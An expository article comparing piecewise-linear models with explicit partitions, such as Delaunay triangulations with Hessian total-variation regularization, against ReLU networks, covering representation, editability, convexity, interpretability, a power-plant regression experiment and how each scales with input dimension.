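# Piecewise-Linear Models with Explicit Partitions Compared with ReLU Networks

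## Two ways to store a piecewise-linear function

A piecewise-linear function equals a linear formula plus a constant on each of finitely many pieces of its input space. An income tax with brackets is an example with one input, since the tax owed rises at one rate up to a threshold and at a higher rate above it. With more inputs, the pieces are polygons, polyhedra or their higher-dimensional counterparts. With enough pieces, such a function can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as desired. Engineers use these functions in calibration tables, finite element simulations and controllers. Networks of rectified linear units (ReLU networks), which are among the most widely used neural networks, also compute piecewise-linear functions.

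A modeller can store a piecewise-linear function in two ways. One is to list the pieces explicitly, as in a grid, and record the linear function on each. The other is to train a ReLU network, which defines the pieces implicitly by which units are active for a given input. Both can compute exactly the same function, but they differ in which numbers are stored, how changing one of those numbers affects the function, and how hard it is to prove anything about the result.

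Piecewise-linear functions can have jumps at the borders between pieces, as Tao, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *Piecewise Linear Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. Most of those used in practice are continuous, and from here on "piecewise-linear" implies continuity unless a jump is mentioned.

### Cells and vertex values

A partition divides the input space into pieces that overlap only along their borders. It is explicit if its pieces, then called cells, can be stored and listed, as with a grid, a triangulation or a table of polyhedra. The most literal way to store the function is to give every cell its own boundary inequalities and its own formula. Tao and colleagues consider this intractable when there are many cells, because it requires too many parameters. To keep the function continuous, the modeller must also make neighbouring formulas agree along every shared border.

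Storing the function's values at the corners, or vertices, of simplices avoids that work. A simplex is the simplest solid in a given dimension, such as a segment in one dimension, a triangle in two or a tetrahedron in three. In d dimensions it has d + 1 vertices. A linear formula in d inputs has d slopes and one constant, so the values at the vertices determine it. A triangulation divides the domain into simplices that meet only in whole shared faces. Neighbouring simplices use the same vertex values along their common face, so the function is automatically continuous.

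Any point inside a simplex is a weighted average of the vertices, with non-negative weights that add up to one, called barycentric weights. The function's value at that point is the average of the vertex values with the same weights. For example, in a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and vertex values 2, 5 and 3, the point (0.2, 0.3) has weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, so the function there equals 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.9.

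Goujon, Campos and Unser (2022), in *Stable Parametrization of Continuous and Piecewise-Linear Functions*, write the function as a weighted sum of hat functions, one per vertex. Each hat function equals 1 at its own vertex and 0 at all the others, and it is 0 outside the cells that touch its vertex. Its coefficient is the function's value at that vertex.

The four corner values of a rectangle usually do not lie on a single plane (for example, 0, 0, 0 and 1), so a rectangular grid model is piecewise linear only after each box is divided into simplices. There are standard ways to do this in any dimension.

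### From switched-on units to one linear formula

Each hidden unit of a ReLU network forms a weighted sum of the numbers arriving from the layer before, adds a constant to get z, and outputs max(0, z). The unit is on when z is positive and off otherwise. The final layer takes a weighted sum plus a constant, without the cut-off at zero. Write A₁ for the matrix of first-layer weights and b₁ for the constants. With two hidden layers the computation runs

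h₁ = max(0, A₁x + b₁), h₂ = max(0, A₂h₁ + b₂), output = A₃h₂ + b₃.

The activation pattern is the list of which hidden units are on and which are off. For all inputs with the same pattern, the max in the first layer keeps the same entries and sets the rest to zero. Multiplying by a diagonal matrix D₁ of ones and zeros does the same thing, so h₁ = D₁(A₁x + b₁), which is linear in x plus a constant. The second layer applies another weighted sum and another mask, D₂, to h₁. Both steps preserve this form, so the result is also linear in x plus a constant. The slopes of the output are the single row A₃D₂A₂D₁A₁. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) give this masked product for any depth in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*.

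The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. Its borders are also flat, because each z is a linear formula as long as the earlier units keep their states.

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, work through a network with inputs x and y, two hidden layers of three units, and all constants zero. The first layer's sums are x, y and −y, and its outputs are u₁, u₂ and u₃. The second layer's sums are −u₁ + u₂ − u₃, u₂ and u₃, and its outputs are v₁, v₂ and v₃. The network returns v₁ − v₂ + v₃. Where 0 < x < y, the first two units of each layer are on and the third is off. The u's are then x, y and 0, the v's are y − x, y and 0, and the output is (y − x) − y = −x. Across the line y = x, where 0 < y < x, the first unit of the second layer turns off and the output becomes −y.

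That unit switches along a bent line, which follows y = x where x is positive and y = 0 where x is negative, because u₁ is off there. First-layer units always switch along a straight line, or a hyperplane in higher dimensions. *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks* (Huang, 2026) shows in general that units in deeper layers can switch along a bent surface.

Linear regions are also more numerous than the pieces visible in a plot. This network computes max(−y, min(0, −x)), which uses just three formulas: 0, −x and −y. But it has seven activation patterns, two of which cover only a half-line. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) gives an upper bound of 2^N patterns for a network with N hidden units, though usually many of them never occur. Stargalla and colleagues identify six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in the literature and prove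 that exact counting is #P-hard under all six, even with one hidden layer. This means that no efficient algorithm for it exists unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

### The same functions in both forms

Every ReLU network is piecewise linear because it has finitely many activation patterns and one linear formula for each. It is continuous because weighted sums and max(0, z) are continuous, and so is any composition of them.

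*Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (Arora, Basu and colleagues, 2016) proved the converse, that every continuous piecewise-linear function can be represented exactly by some ReLU network. The proof starts from a theorem by Wang and Sun that any such function of n inputs can be written by adding and subtracting terms, each the maximum of at most n + 1 linear formulas. A network can compute the larger of two numbers through the identity max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), carrying a forward as ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a). It can find the maximum of many numbers by comparing them in pairs, then comparing the larger numbers from each pair, until one remains. This takes about log₂(n + 1) rounds, and each round needs one hidden layer.

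Until recently, it was not known whether the extra layers were needed. Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) proved in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* that two hidden layers suffice for any number of inputs. One hidden layer is not enough, since it cannot compute even the maximum of three independent inputs. Using only two may require much wider layers, though. Zimmermann (2026), in *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*, constructs such a network for the maximum of N inputs. The width of its first layer grows like N², and the bound on the width of the second is 2 to a power of order N log N. For three inputs, the layers have 7 and 5 units. These widths are upper bounds, so smaller networks may exist.

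Converting a ReLU network to an explicit partition is simpler in principle. Any polyhedron can be cut into simplices, so on a bounded domain any ReLU network can be stored as vertex values on some triangulation. That triangulation has to suit the function, because a model with fixed cells can represent only functions whose bends lie on the cell borders.

### A tent stored twice

A piecewise-linear function with vertices at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 can be stored as its values at those points. For example, interpolating the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 gives a tent with its peak at 0.5. This takes five numbers, while storing a slope and a constant for each of the four cells takes eight. Three of the eight are redundant because the formulas must agree at the three interior vertices.

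On the same interval, this network with one hidden layer gives the same tent:

f(x) = 4 ReLU(x − 0.25) − 8 ReLU(x − 0.5) + 4 ReLU(x − 0.75).

Each coefficient is the change in slope at that unit's threshold. The slope is 0 at first, 4 after the first threshold, 4 − 8 = −4 after the second, and 0 again after the third. The units switch on one after another as x grows, so only four of the eight on/off patterns occur. Three units is the minimum for a single hidden layer, because Arora and colleagues prove that a one-input function with p pieces needs at least p − 1 units, and the tent has four pieces.

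Suppose the peak should be 1.25 instead of 1. In the vertex form, we overwrite the middle value. In the network, the obvious choice is the weight that produces the rise, so we might change the first 4 to a 5.

| | f(0) | f(0.25) | f(0.5) | f(0.75) | f(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle vertex value raised to 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| First ReLU weight raised from 4 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

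Both edits fix the peak. The first changes the function only on the two cells that meet at 0.5. The second raises it everywhere to the right of 0.25, and the error grows with distance. To produce the intended function, all three of the network's weights must change, to 5, −10 and 5. Goujon and colleagues likewise note that moving one point alters one hat term but three ReLU terms. They also compare condition numbers, which measure how much solving for the coefficients can magnify small errors in the data. With K points in one dimension, the condition number is 1 for vertex values and grows at least as fast as K^(3/2) for the ReLU form.

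Some edits are simpler in the network. Making the function steeper everywhere beyond 0.25 means changing one ReLU weight, whereas the vertex form needs three new values. Another reason the network's weights are harder to interpret is that they are not unique. The term 4 ReLU(x − 0.25) equals 2 ReLU(2x − 0.5), for example, and infinitely many sets of weights give the same function, while on a given triangulation the function has only one set of vertex values.

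In a second layer, a single unit can add more than one breakpoint. Applying another ReLU to f(x) − 0.5 gives a smaller tent that starts at 0.375 and ends at 0.625. The unit creates two new breakpoints, one at each place where its input changes sign. *Optimal approximation of smooth functions by ReLU neural networks* (2026) uses this effect, which also lets the number of regions in a deep network grow much faster than the number of units.

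### When the partition stops moving

How the function is stored is separate from when the partition is fixed. The strictest option is to fix the partition before seeing the data, for example as a uniform grid. The output at each data point is then a weighted sum of vertex values, with known weights of which at most d + 1 are non-zero. Fitting by least squares becomes a convex problem, so there are no poor local minima. However, a uniform grid also places vertices where there are no data, and the data alone cannot determine the values there.

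A less rigid option is to choose the partition from the data and then freeze it. *Delaunay-Triangulation-Based Learning with Hessian Total-Variation Regularization* (Pourya, Goujon and Unser, 2022) adapts the vertices to the problem and joins them by a Delaunay triangulation. This allows no vertex inside the sphere through the corners of any simplex and so, in the plane, avoids skinny triangles. The vertices are then "immutable", fitting adjusts only their values, and the problem stays convex. With irregular cells, however, equal changes to two vertex values may have very unequal effects on the model. Goujon and colleagues prove that this imbalance is at most √(d + 2) times the square root of the ratio between the largest and the smallest volume of cells surrounding a vertex. On a regular grid, away from the edges, the ratio is 1.

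Both count as predetermined partitions because their cells are set before the values are fitted and do not move during fitting.

An ordinary ReLU network instead learns the partition together with the values. Training changes the thresholds and slopes at once, and they interact. If the tent's middle threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.6 and the weights stay the same, the peak moves to 0.6 and rises to 1.4, and the function levels off at 0.8 instead of returning to 0. Learning the partition lets the network place its bends to fit the data, but it makes the fitting problem non-convex in general. Correcting a value can also move region boundaries, unless one uses a repair method that separates the two.

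A ReLU network can also have a fixed partition. If the tent's three thresholds are held fixed and only the outer weights are trained, the least-squares fit is convex again. *Exact Representation of Piecewise Polynomial Finite Element Functions by Two-Hidden-Layer Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) applies this idea to engineering meshes, with activations that include powers of ReLU. The method uses no gradient training, because the geometry and the polynomial degree determine the hidden weights and linear algebra gives the output coefficients. Conversely, the vertices of an explicit triangulation can move during fitting, which keeps the partition visible but makes the problem nonconvex. So when an explicit model and a network perform differently on a task, the cause may be how the function is stored, whether the partition is fixed, or both.

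### Yardsticks

Five criteria help to compare such models. The first is transparency, meaning whether a person can tell what a stored number does. Pourya and colleagues call their model directly interpretable because each parameter is the function's value at a known point. That is a fair description of single parameters, but a person can understand every entry in a table of a million and still have little idea of the function's overall shape.

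Editing concerns how far a change spreads and whether one can predict its effects. Constraint is the ability to impose or verify a rule for every input, not only for tested ones. Simplices make this easier because a linear formula on a simplex reaches its highest value at a vertex, so "the output never exceeds 1" holds everywhere exactly when it holds for the values stored at the vertices. With a trained network, the proof has to cover every linear region in some way, and even counting those regions is hard.

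Accuracy is the error on held-out data. It means little without the size of the model, because more cells or units usually allow a closer fit. Expressiveness is the range of functions a model could represent, regardless of how well it is fitted. With no limit on size and a free choice of partition, the two forms can represent the same functions. With a limit on size, they can differ. For example, three ReLU units can put the tent's peak at 0.6, but five vertex values on the tent's grid cannot.

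## Regression on a fixed triangulation against trained ReLU networks

ReLU networks are a common choice for regression, the task of predicting a number from several inputs, given examples of both. Pourya and colleagues proposed their Delaunay method as an alternative. It produces the same kind of function, but from parameters a person can interpret. In one experiment, the method predicted a power plant's output slightly better than the networks they trained, with far fewer parameters.

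### From data points to a surface

The method first rescales the input variables so that each has the same spread, because the Delaunay rule depends on distances and changing one variable's units could otherwise produce different cells. Each distinct input point in the training data then becomes a vertex. When several examples share the same input point, Pourya and colleagues keep one vertex and average the outputs.

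The Delaunay rule joins the vertices into simplices that fill the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex region containing all the points. The rule does not use the outputs, so if the target function has a sharp ridge, cell borders follow it only where vertices happen to lie along it.

The only parameters are the hat functions' coefficients, which are the values at the vertices. With four inputs, every prediction inside the hull is a weighted average of five of these values.

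Setting each vertex value to the measured output would give zero training error but also fit the noise, so the method adds a penalty that flattens the surface.

### Penalizing changes of slope

The penalty is called Hessian total variation, after the Hessian, the matrix of a function's second derivatives. In a piecewise-linear function, these derivatives are zero inside every cell, and all the bending happens at the borders. The penalty therefore adds up the bends:

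HTV(f) = Σ ‖a_A − a_B‖ × size of the face shared by A and B.

The sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring simplices A and B, and a_A is the list of slopes in A. The size of a face is its length in two dimensions, its area in three, and 1 in one dimension, where a face is a single point. The tent from the previous section has slopes 0, 4, −4 and 0, so its penalty is 4 + 8 + 4 = 16.

In an example with two inputs, the diagonal from (1, 0) to (0, 1) divides the unit square into two triangles, and the function is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other three corners. It is 0 throughout the lower triangle and x + y − 1 in the upper one, so both slopes change by 1 across the diagonal. This slope change has length √2, as does the diagonal, so the penalty is their product, 2. For arbitrary corner values, the penalty is 2|c₁₁ − c₁₀ − c₀₁ + c₀₀|, where cᵢⱼ is the value at (i, j). This is zero exactly when the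 four values lie on one plane.

The expression inside the absolute value bars is linear in the vertex values, and the same is true for every shared face in any dimension. The formulas on two neighbouring simplices must agree along their shared face, so their slopes can differ only in the direction perpendicular to it. The length of the slope change is therefore the absolute value of a single number, which is linear in the values at the d + 2 vertices of the two simplices.

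### Convex and non-convex fitting

Fitting means choosing the list of vertex values c that minimizes

½‖y − Hc‖² + λ‖Lc‖₁.

Here y lists the measured outputs, and each row of H holds the barycentric weights of one data point. Each row of L computes the slope change across one face, multiplied by the face's size. The subscript 1 denotes the sum of absolute values, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Statisticians call this form a generalized lasso.

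A function is convex if its value at a weighted average of two points is never higher than the same weighted average of its values at those points. This objective is convex because it is a sum of squares and absolute values of linear expressions, so any local minimum is a global one. When the vertices are the training points, H is the identity matrix and the minimum is also unique, so the same data, triangulation and λ give the same model, apart from numerical error.

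In this case, Pourya and colleagues compute the solution from a vector u that has one entry between −λ and λ for each shared face. The fitted values are c = y − Lᵀu, so each vertex value is the measured output minus a combination of corrections from nearby faces. When λ = 0, the corrections are all zero and the surface passes through every data point.

Training a ReLU network has no such guarantee, as the tent shows. Its first two units have weights 4 and −8 and thresholds 0.25 and 0.5. Swapping these units changes the list of parameters but not the function, so both lists fit the tent perfectly. Halfway between the lists, both units have weight −2 and threshold 0.375, and the network computes −4 ReLU(x − 0.375) + 4 ReLU(x − 0.75), which falls to −1.5 and stays there. If the objective were convex, the parameters halfway between two perfect fits would also fit perfectly, so the objective is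 not convex. This does not prove that training will get stuck, and large networks often reach a low training error in practice, but the result can depend on the random starting weights and the training schedule.

Convexity applies only to choosing the vertex values for a given triangulation and λ. The modeller still has to choose λ, usually by comparing errors on held-out validation data, and the solution that minimizes the training objective may not predict best on new data.

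### Fewer pieces, but not always the fewest

A penalty on absolute values tends to make many of the penalized terms exactly zero, because its pull towards zero does not weaken as a term shrinks. When a term is zero, two neighbouring simplices have the same formula and merge into one piece. As λ grows, the surface has fewer pieces, until a single linear formula remains.

*Measuring Complexity of Learning Schemes Using Hessian-Schatten Total Variation* (Aziznejad, Campos and Unser, 2023) describes the Hessian total variation penalty as a convex relaxation of the number of linear regions. It also gives a reason to prefer the penalty to the count. If a function consists of a few large pieces plus a tiny ripple with many small pieces around the data points, the count is very high even though the ripple hardly affects predictions. The ripple adds correspondingly little to the penalty.

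The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. *Learning of Continuous and Piecewise-Linear Functions with Hessian Total-Variation Regularization* (Campos, Aziznejad and Unser, 2021) developed the forerunner of the Delaunay method, for two inputs and a regular lattice of equilateral triangles. Its hat functions are all shifted copies of a single function, a box spline. One test looked for the lowest-penalty surface through 12 samples from a pyramid. The lattice could represent surfaces with hundreds of faces. Repeated runs gave solutions with 12, 7 and 6 faces, all with the same minimal penalty. Minimizing the penalty therefore removed most of the faces but did not determine how many were left.

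Campos and colleagues also compared the lattice model with ReLU networks. On 200 noisy samples of a piecewise-linear function, a lattice with 4,225 parameters had a mean squared test error of 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, against 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ for a network with 198,401 parameters. They then sampled the network at the lattice points and measured how often the slope changed noticeably between neighbouring triangles. The slope changed in 63% of cases for the network and 27% for the lattice model. A stronger penalty reduced the lattice model's share to 16% but raised its error to 4.4 × 10⁻⁵.

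On a height map of a human face with 8,000 training points, the lattice model had an error of 3.0 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ for the network. The lattice had 38,025 vertices, nearly five for every data point, so the data alone could not determine the values at all of them. The penalty determines the rest by keeping the surface as flat as the nearby data allow.

A regular lattice becomes impractical as input variables are added because the number of vertices grows exponentially. The Delaunay method therefore puts vertices only where there are data. On noisy face data with 15,000 training points, Pourya and colleagues found that placing vertices at the data points gave a test error comparable to that of a 128 × 128 lattice.

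Fits to 4,800 randomly chosen points from an elevation map of the Matterhorn, a Swiss mountain, show the effect of λ. As λ increases, small fluctuations disappear and the slopes merge into large flat facets, while the main ridges remain. The maximum slope of the surface also decreases.

### The power-plant experiment

The power-plant data set has 9,568 samples from a combined-cycle plant, which uses both gas and steam turbines. The task is to predict the plant's electrical output from four inputs: air temperature, air pressure, humidity and the vacuum at the steam turbine's exhaust. Pourya and colleagues averaged their results over 30 random splits of the data. The last column below gives the square root of the test error, in megawatts.

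| Model | Parameters | Mean squared test error | Square root (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 5 | 20.71 | 4.55 |
| ReLU networks | 202,201 to 1,408,201 | 14.24 to 15.50 | 3.77 to 3.94 |
| Delaunay triangulation | 5,725 | 13.14 | 3.62 |

The networks ranged from six to 36 hidden layers of 200 units each. The triangulation's squared error was about 8% lower than the best network's, a difference of 0.15 MW after taking square roots. The gap between linear regression and any of the other models was much larger.

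The gap in parameters, a factor of 35 to 246, overstates the difference in size. The triangulated model must also store the four coordinates of every vertex, which brings it to about 28,600 numbers, and it must either store a list of simplices or recompute them. The experiment also doesn't show that a network needs 200,000 weights for this task, since a much smaller one might have done as well.

The two kinds of model differ in their penalty, as well as in how they are stored and whether their partition is fixed. In the version published in 2023, Pourya and colleagues regularized the networks with weight decay, which penalizes large weights and has no simple geometric effect on the surface. Any of these differences could explain the lower error.

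In that version's discussion, Pourya and colleagues more modestly describe the method's performance as "on par" with that of neural networks. They use four data sets with two to seven inputs, leave out the 36-layer network and train the others for less time. They also compare the method with linear regression and a kernel method, but not with tree ensembles such as random forests or gradient boosting, which are standard choices for tabular data of this size. The power-plant result is good evidence that a fixed triangulation can match ordinary ReLU networks when there are four inputs and thousands of samples, but it gives little indication of how close either comes to the best available predictor.

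### Reading 5,725 vertex values

The model is most clearly interpretable for a single prediction. An engineer can list the five training points at the corners of the simplex containing the input, with their weights and vertex values, and check the weighted average by hand. If the prediction looks wrong, the engineer knows which values to examine.

The activation pattern of a ReLU network also gives the exact linear formula at any single point, including the effect of each input. The two models differ more over the function as a whole. Goujon, Etemadi and Unser (2024) note in *On the number of regions of piecewise linear neural networks* that a network's regions can be described locally, but that mapping all of them becomes less tractable as the number of inputs grows. With a triangulation, a program can go through every cell and find, for example, the steepest slope. That slope is the function's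 exact Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which the output can change with the input. Computing this constant for a ReLU network is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

A program can use such a list more easily than a person can. Someone who wants to know how air temperature affects the plant's output will find a separate answer in every cell. For evenly scattered random points in four dimensions, a classical formula gives about 32 simplices per point, so 5,725 vertices probably produce on the order of 100,000 cells. The penalty merges some of them, but Pourya and colleagues do not count the remaining pieces for this data set. Instead, they resample each model on a separate random triangulation and measure how often neighbouring cells are almost coplanar. Linear regression gives a single number for the effect of temperature, but its error is 4.55 MW rather than 3.62 MW.

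The low training error (1.04, against a test error of 13.14) also limits what a reader can learn from the vertex values. Since the vertices are the training points, the stored values differ from the measured outputs by only about 1 MW (root mean square), while predictions for new points are off by 3.6 MW. Reading the parameters is therefore much like reading the original data table. The close fit did not prevent good predictions here, and it may resemble the harmless ripple that Aziznejad and colleagues describe. But it suggests that much of the surface's fine structure is noise, which a reader could mistake for a property of the plant.

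Pourya and colleagues call their method interpretable because it has stable parameters, direct access to the linear regions, a penalty that favours simple functions, and a guaranteed global minimum. The guaranteed minimum makes the fit reproducible, but a reproducible model can still be hard to understand. The penalty could simplify the model a great deal, as in the Matterhorn example, if λ were set higher than the value that predicts best.

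### What stability means

Goujon and colleagues define stability through two inequalities:

A‖c‖ ≤ ‖f‖ ≤ B‖c‖.

Here ‖c‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared vertex values, ‖f‖ is the square root of the integral of f², and A and B are positive constants. Because f depends linearly on c, the inequalities also hold for the difference between two models. The right-hand inequality means that a small change in the vertex values changes the function only slightly. The left-hand inequality means that two functions that are close must have similar vertex values, so two different sets of vertex values cannot give the same function. The ratio B/A is the condition number.

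On a segment of length 1, for instance, end values of 1 and 1 give a constant function whose square has integral 1. End values of 1 and −1 give a line through zero whose square has integral 1/3. The two lists of values have the same size, but the functions differ in size by a factor of √3. For a simplex in d dimensions, the largest possible factor is the √(d + 2) in the bound given earlier, which is about 3.3 for nine inputs. Goujon and colleagues show that such extremes are rare. For randomly chosen vertex values, the size of the function is on average at most √2 times the lower limit, in any dimension.

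Uneven cell sizes are a bigger problem. Placing vertices at data points makes them likely, because cells are small where the data are dense and large where the data are sparse.

No finite B exists for ReLU terms on an unbounded domain, because changing one weight can change the function by an arbitrarily large amount. On a bounded domain, the change is finite but can still be large.

Stability in this sense concerns the link between the stored numbers and the function, and does not guarantee that fitting the model to a new sample would give similar values. Correcting a training measurement and refitting can also have a less local effect than editing a vertex value by hand, because the penalty can cause values at more distant vertices to change.

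### Outside the data and beyond nine inputs

The vertex values define the function only inside the convex hull. For a point outside, Pourya and colleagues find the nearest point of the hull and return the value there. This keeps the function continuous and piecewise linear everywhere and leaves its Lipschitz constant unchanged. Using the value of the nearest vertex instead would create jumps.

With one input, such as temperature, the triangulated model's prediction stays constant beyond the last data point, so a day hotter than any in the data gets the same prediction as the hottest day recorded. A ReLU network continues along the linear formula of its outermost region. The triangulated model therefore misses any trend that continues beyond the data, while the network can predict impossible values far from the data.

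The number of inputs is a harder limit. Pourya and colleagues use the triangulation routine in SciPy, a Python library, which they say can safely handle up to nine inputs, with ten or more being challenging in practice. The formula that gives 32 simplices per point in four dimensions gives 2 in the plane, about 7 in three dimensions and roughly 870,000 in nine. Edge effects reduce these figures in small data sets, but the growth remains steep. The bottleneck is the number of cells, since there is still only one parameter per vertex. Each shared face also adds a term to the penalty. By contrast, an extra input adds only 200 weights to a network with 200 units in its first layer. The next section discusses whether either model then has enough data to predict well.

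### Later work on triangulated models

One way to avoid this limit is to compute only part of the triangulation. In *Crystallization Learning with the Delaunay Triangulation*, Gu and Yin find only the simplices closest to the point where they want a prediction, then fit a local linear model to the data points at their corners. They continued this approach in *Hierarchical and Stochastic Crystallization Learning* (2025). The method uses the triangulation's geometry without the computation needed to build all of it, but it doesn't produce a complete table of cells and values to inspect or edit.

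In low dimensions, very large meshes are manageable. In one example, *Radiance Meshes for Volumetric Reconstruction* (2025) reconstructs a three-dimensional scene using a Delaunay mesh with 1.2 million tetrahedra, which takes about 92 milliseconds to recompute. The vertices move during training, and the program updates the mesh every ten steps, so the partition is explicit but not fixed in advance.

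*Simplex-FEM Networks (SiFEN)* (2025) likewise learns the positions of the vertices, and in two dimensions it also changes which vertices are connected. Switching a connection is discrete and has no derivative, so training treats the current connections as constant when computing gradients. Learning the triangulation lets the cells adapt to the target function, which the Delaunay rule alone cannot ensure, but it makes fitting non-convex. SiFEN also replaces the linear formulas with polynomials.

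The creases of a piecewise-linear surface can be a defect when fitting images. *Neural Harmonic Textures for High-Quality Primitive Based Neural Reconstruction* (2026) includes an image-fitting experiment on a triangular mesh with movable vertices. Linear interpolation caused visible artifacts because the slope jumps at every edge. The remedy was cubic interpolation, with ten control points per triangle instead of three vertex values, which makes the slopes match across edges.

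## What a fixed partition costs as the number of inputs grows

Computing a full triangulation becomes difficult beyond about nine inputs. Even with unlimited computing power, a fixed partition would need enough cells to follow the function's bends without knowing their positions in advance, and the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. A ReLU network can, at least in principle, move its own bends to where the function bends.

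### One slanted crease

A single ReLU unit exactly computes the function max(0, w·x − b), where w·x is the weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. The function is zero on one side of a flat boundary and rises linearly on the other. This boundary, or crease, is slanted to the axes if more than one weight is non-zero. With ten inputs, the unit needs ten weights and a constant.

Suppose the ten inputs lie between 0 and 1, every weight is 0.1 and b is 0.45. The function is then the amount by which the average input exceeds 0.45. A grid with 11 points per axis has 11¹⁰ vertices, or about 26 billion. Storing a four-byte value at each vertex takes about 100 gigabytes.

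The grid model still makes errors along the crease. In a standard way of dividing a box into simplices, all the simplices share the diagonal from the box's lowest corner to its highest. In the box between 0.4 and 0.5 on every axis, the function is 0 at the lowest corner and 0.05 at the highest, so the model returns 0.025 at the centre, where the true value is 0. Lowering the model's values at the corners would reduce this error but create errors there. The function never exceeds 0.55, and no choice of corner values brings the largest error below 0.0125.

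Interpolation is exact in boxes that the crease misses, but the crease crosses about a third of the 10 billion boxes. Halving the grid spacing halves the largest error and raises the number of vertices to 21¹⁰, or about 17 trillion.

The slant of the crease matters as much as the number of inputs. A crease at x₁ = 0.5 causes no error because it runs along cell borders. An explicit partition with just two cells, one on each side of the slanted crease, would also be exact and very easy to read. However, the modeller would have to know w and b before choosing the cells.

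This example suits the network unusually well. If a function had an unrelated value at each of the 26 billion vertices, a network would need at least as many parameters to match them all exactly.

### A square root with 100 cells

Fixed breakpoints can be inefficient even with one input. The function √x on [0, 1] is infinitely steep at 0 and nearly straight close to 1. If a model interpolates it on n equal cells, the largest error is in the first cell, where the model is the line x√n. The gap √x − x√n is largest at x = 1/(4n), where it equals 1/(4√n).

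With breakpoints at (i/n)⁴ for i = 0, 1, …, n, linear interpolation of the square root has an error below 1/(2n²) in every cell. This follows because the largest gap on a cell from p² to q² is (q − p)²/(4(q + p)), where p = ((i − 1)/n)² and q = (i/n)² for the i-th cell.

| | 100 equal cells | Breakpoints at (i/100)⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Width of first cell | 0.01 | 0.00000001 |
| Width of last cell | 0.01 | 0.039 |
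| Largest error | 0.025 | 0.00005 |

Equal cells would need 25 million pieces to match the second error.

A modeller who knows that the function is steep at 0 can choose the second set of breakpoints in advance and keep the advantages of a predetermined partition. In *Equidistribution-based training of Free Knot Splines and ReLU Neural Networks*, Appella, Arridge and colleagues (2024) use a general rule that spaces the breakpoints so that every cell contributes equally to the error. For x^α with α between 0 and 1, the rule puts them at (i/n)^(5/(2α+1)). For the square root, the exponent is 2.5 instead of 4 because they minimize the mean squared error rather than the largest error. If the steep point could be anywhere, however, the modeller cannot fix good breakpoints in advance, because they depend on the outputs.

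A free-knot spline is a one-input model whose breakpoints, or knots, are fitted along with its values. ReLU networks with one hidden layer can represent every piecewise-linear free-knot spline. *Nonlinear Approximation and (Deep) ReLU Networks* (2019) proves that deep ReLU networks of any fixed width of at least four can too, with a number of parameters at most proportional to the number of knots.

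### Barron's two bounds

The crease and the square root are single functions chosen to make a point. A theorem from Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, covers a whole class of functions. It treats a function as a combination of waves and defines

C_f = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω,

where |f̂(ω)| is the strength of the wave with frequency vector ω. The class contains the functions for which C_f is finite. Strong, rapid oscillations make C_f large.

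The upper bound is that, for every function in the class, some network with one hidden layer of n units has a mean squared error of at most (2rC_f)²/n on a ball of radius r. The exponent of n does not depend on the number of inputs, d. Barron's units are sigmoidal, meaning their output goes from 0 to 1 as their input grows. The difference of two ReLU units, max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1), does the same, so 2n ReLU units achieve the same bound.

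The lower bound concerns models that choose n basis functions in advance and fit only their coefficients. For any choice of these functions, there is a function with C_f ≤ C for which the mean squared error on the unit cube is at least a constant times (C/d)² n^(−2/d). The bound applies to hat functions on a grid. It also applies to Pourya and colleagues' Delaunay model for any given set of input points, because the outputs affect only the vertex values.

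With ten inputs, using ten times as many units reduces the network's bound on the squared error by a factor of ten. The lower bound for fixed basis functions falls by that factor only when the number of functions grows 100,000-fold.

Barron proves the upper bound by writing the function as an average over infinitely many possible units and drawing n of them at random. The squared error of a sample average falls in proportion to 1/n, regardless of the dimension. The lower bound uses 2n orthogonal cosine waves. Any n fixed functions can capture, on average, at most half of the waves' squared size, so they approximate at least one wave badly. In high dimensions, many such waves have frequencies low enough that they can be large without exceeding the limit on C_f.

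The comparison favours networks only when there are at least three inputs. Even then, C_f may grow exponentially with d, in which case the network may also need exponentially many units. Barron notes that exponential growth is typical of functions that depend only on the distance from a centre, although for a Gaussian bump C_f grows only like √d. For a smooth function of a single weighted sum, C_f does not grow with d if the weight vector has a fixed length. The slanted crease is just outside the class because functions in the class have continuously changing slopes, but a version with a slightly rounded crease belongs to it.

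### How depth multiplies pieces

Barron's networks have one hidden layer, in which each unit contributes one hyperplane. According to a classical formula that Goujon and colleagues generalize, N hyperplanes divide d-dimensional space into at most

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, min(d, N))

regions, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N hyperplanes. With ten inputs, 100 units can create about 19 trillion regions from 1,201 parameters. With one input, they can create only 101.

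Additional layers can multiply the number of pieces even with one input. The standard example is a sawtooth made from the tent

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5),

which rises from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 and returns to 0 at x = 1. As x goes from 0 to 0.5, T(x) covers the whole interval from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) traces out a complete tent. It traces out another as x goes from 0.5 to 1. Two layers therefore give two teeth, or four linear pieces, and every further layer doubles the number. Ten layers of two units give 1,024 pieces. By the bound of Arora and colleagues, one hidden layer would need at least 1,023 units for the same function, and a vertex model would need 1,025 values. Huang gives a general condition for such growth, which is that each new layer cuts every existing region into at least some fixed number of parts, two or more.

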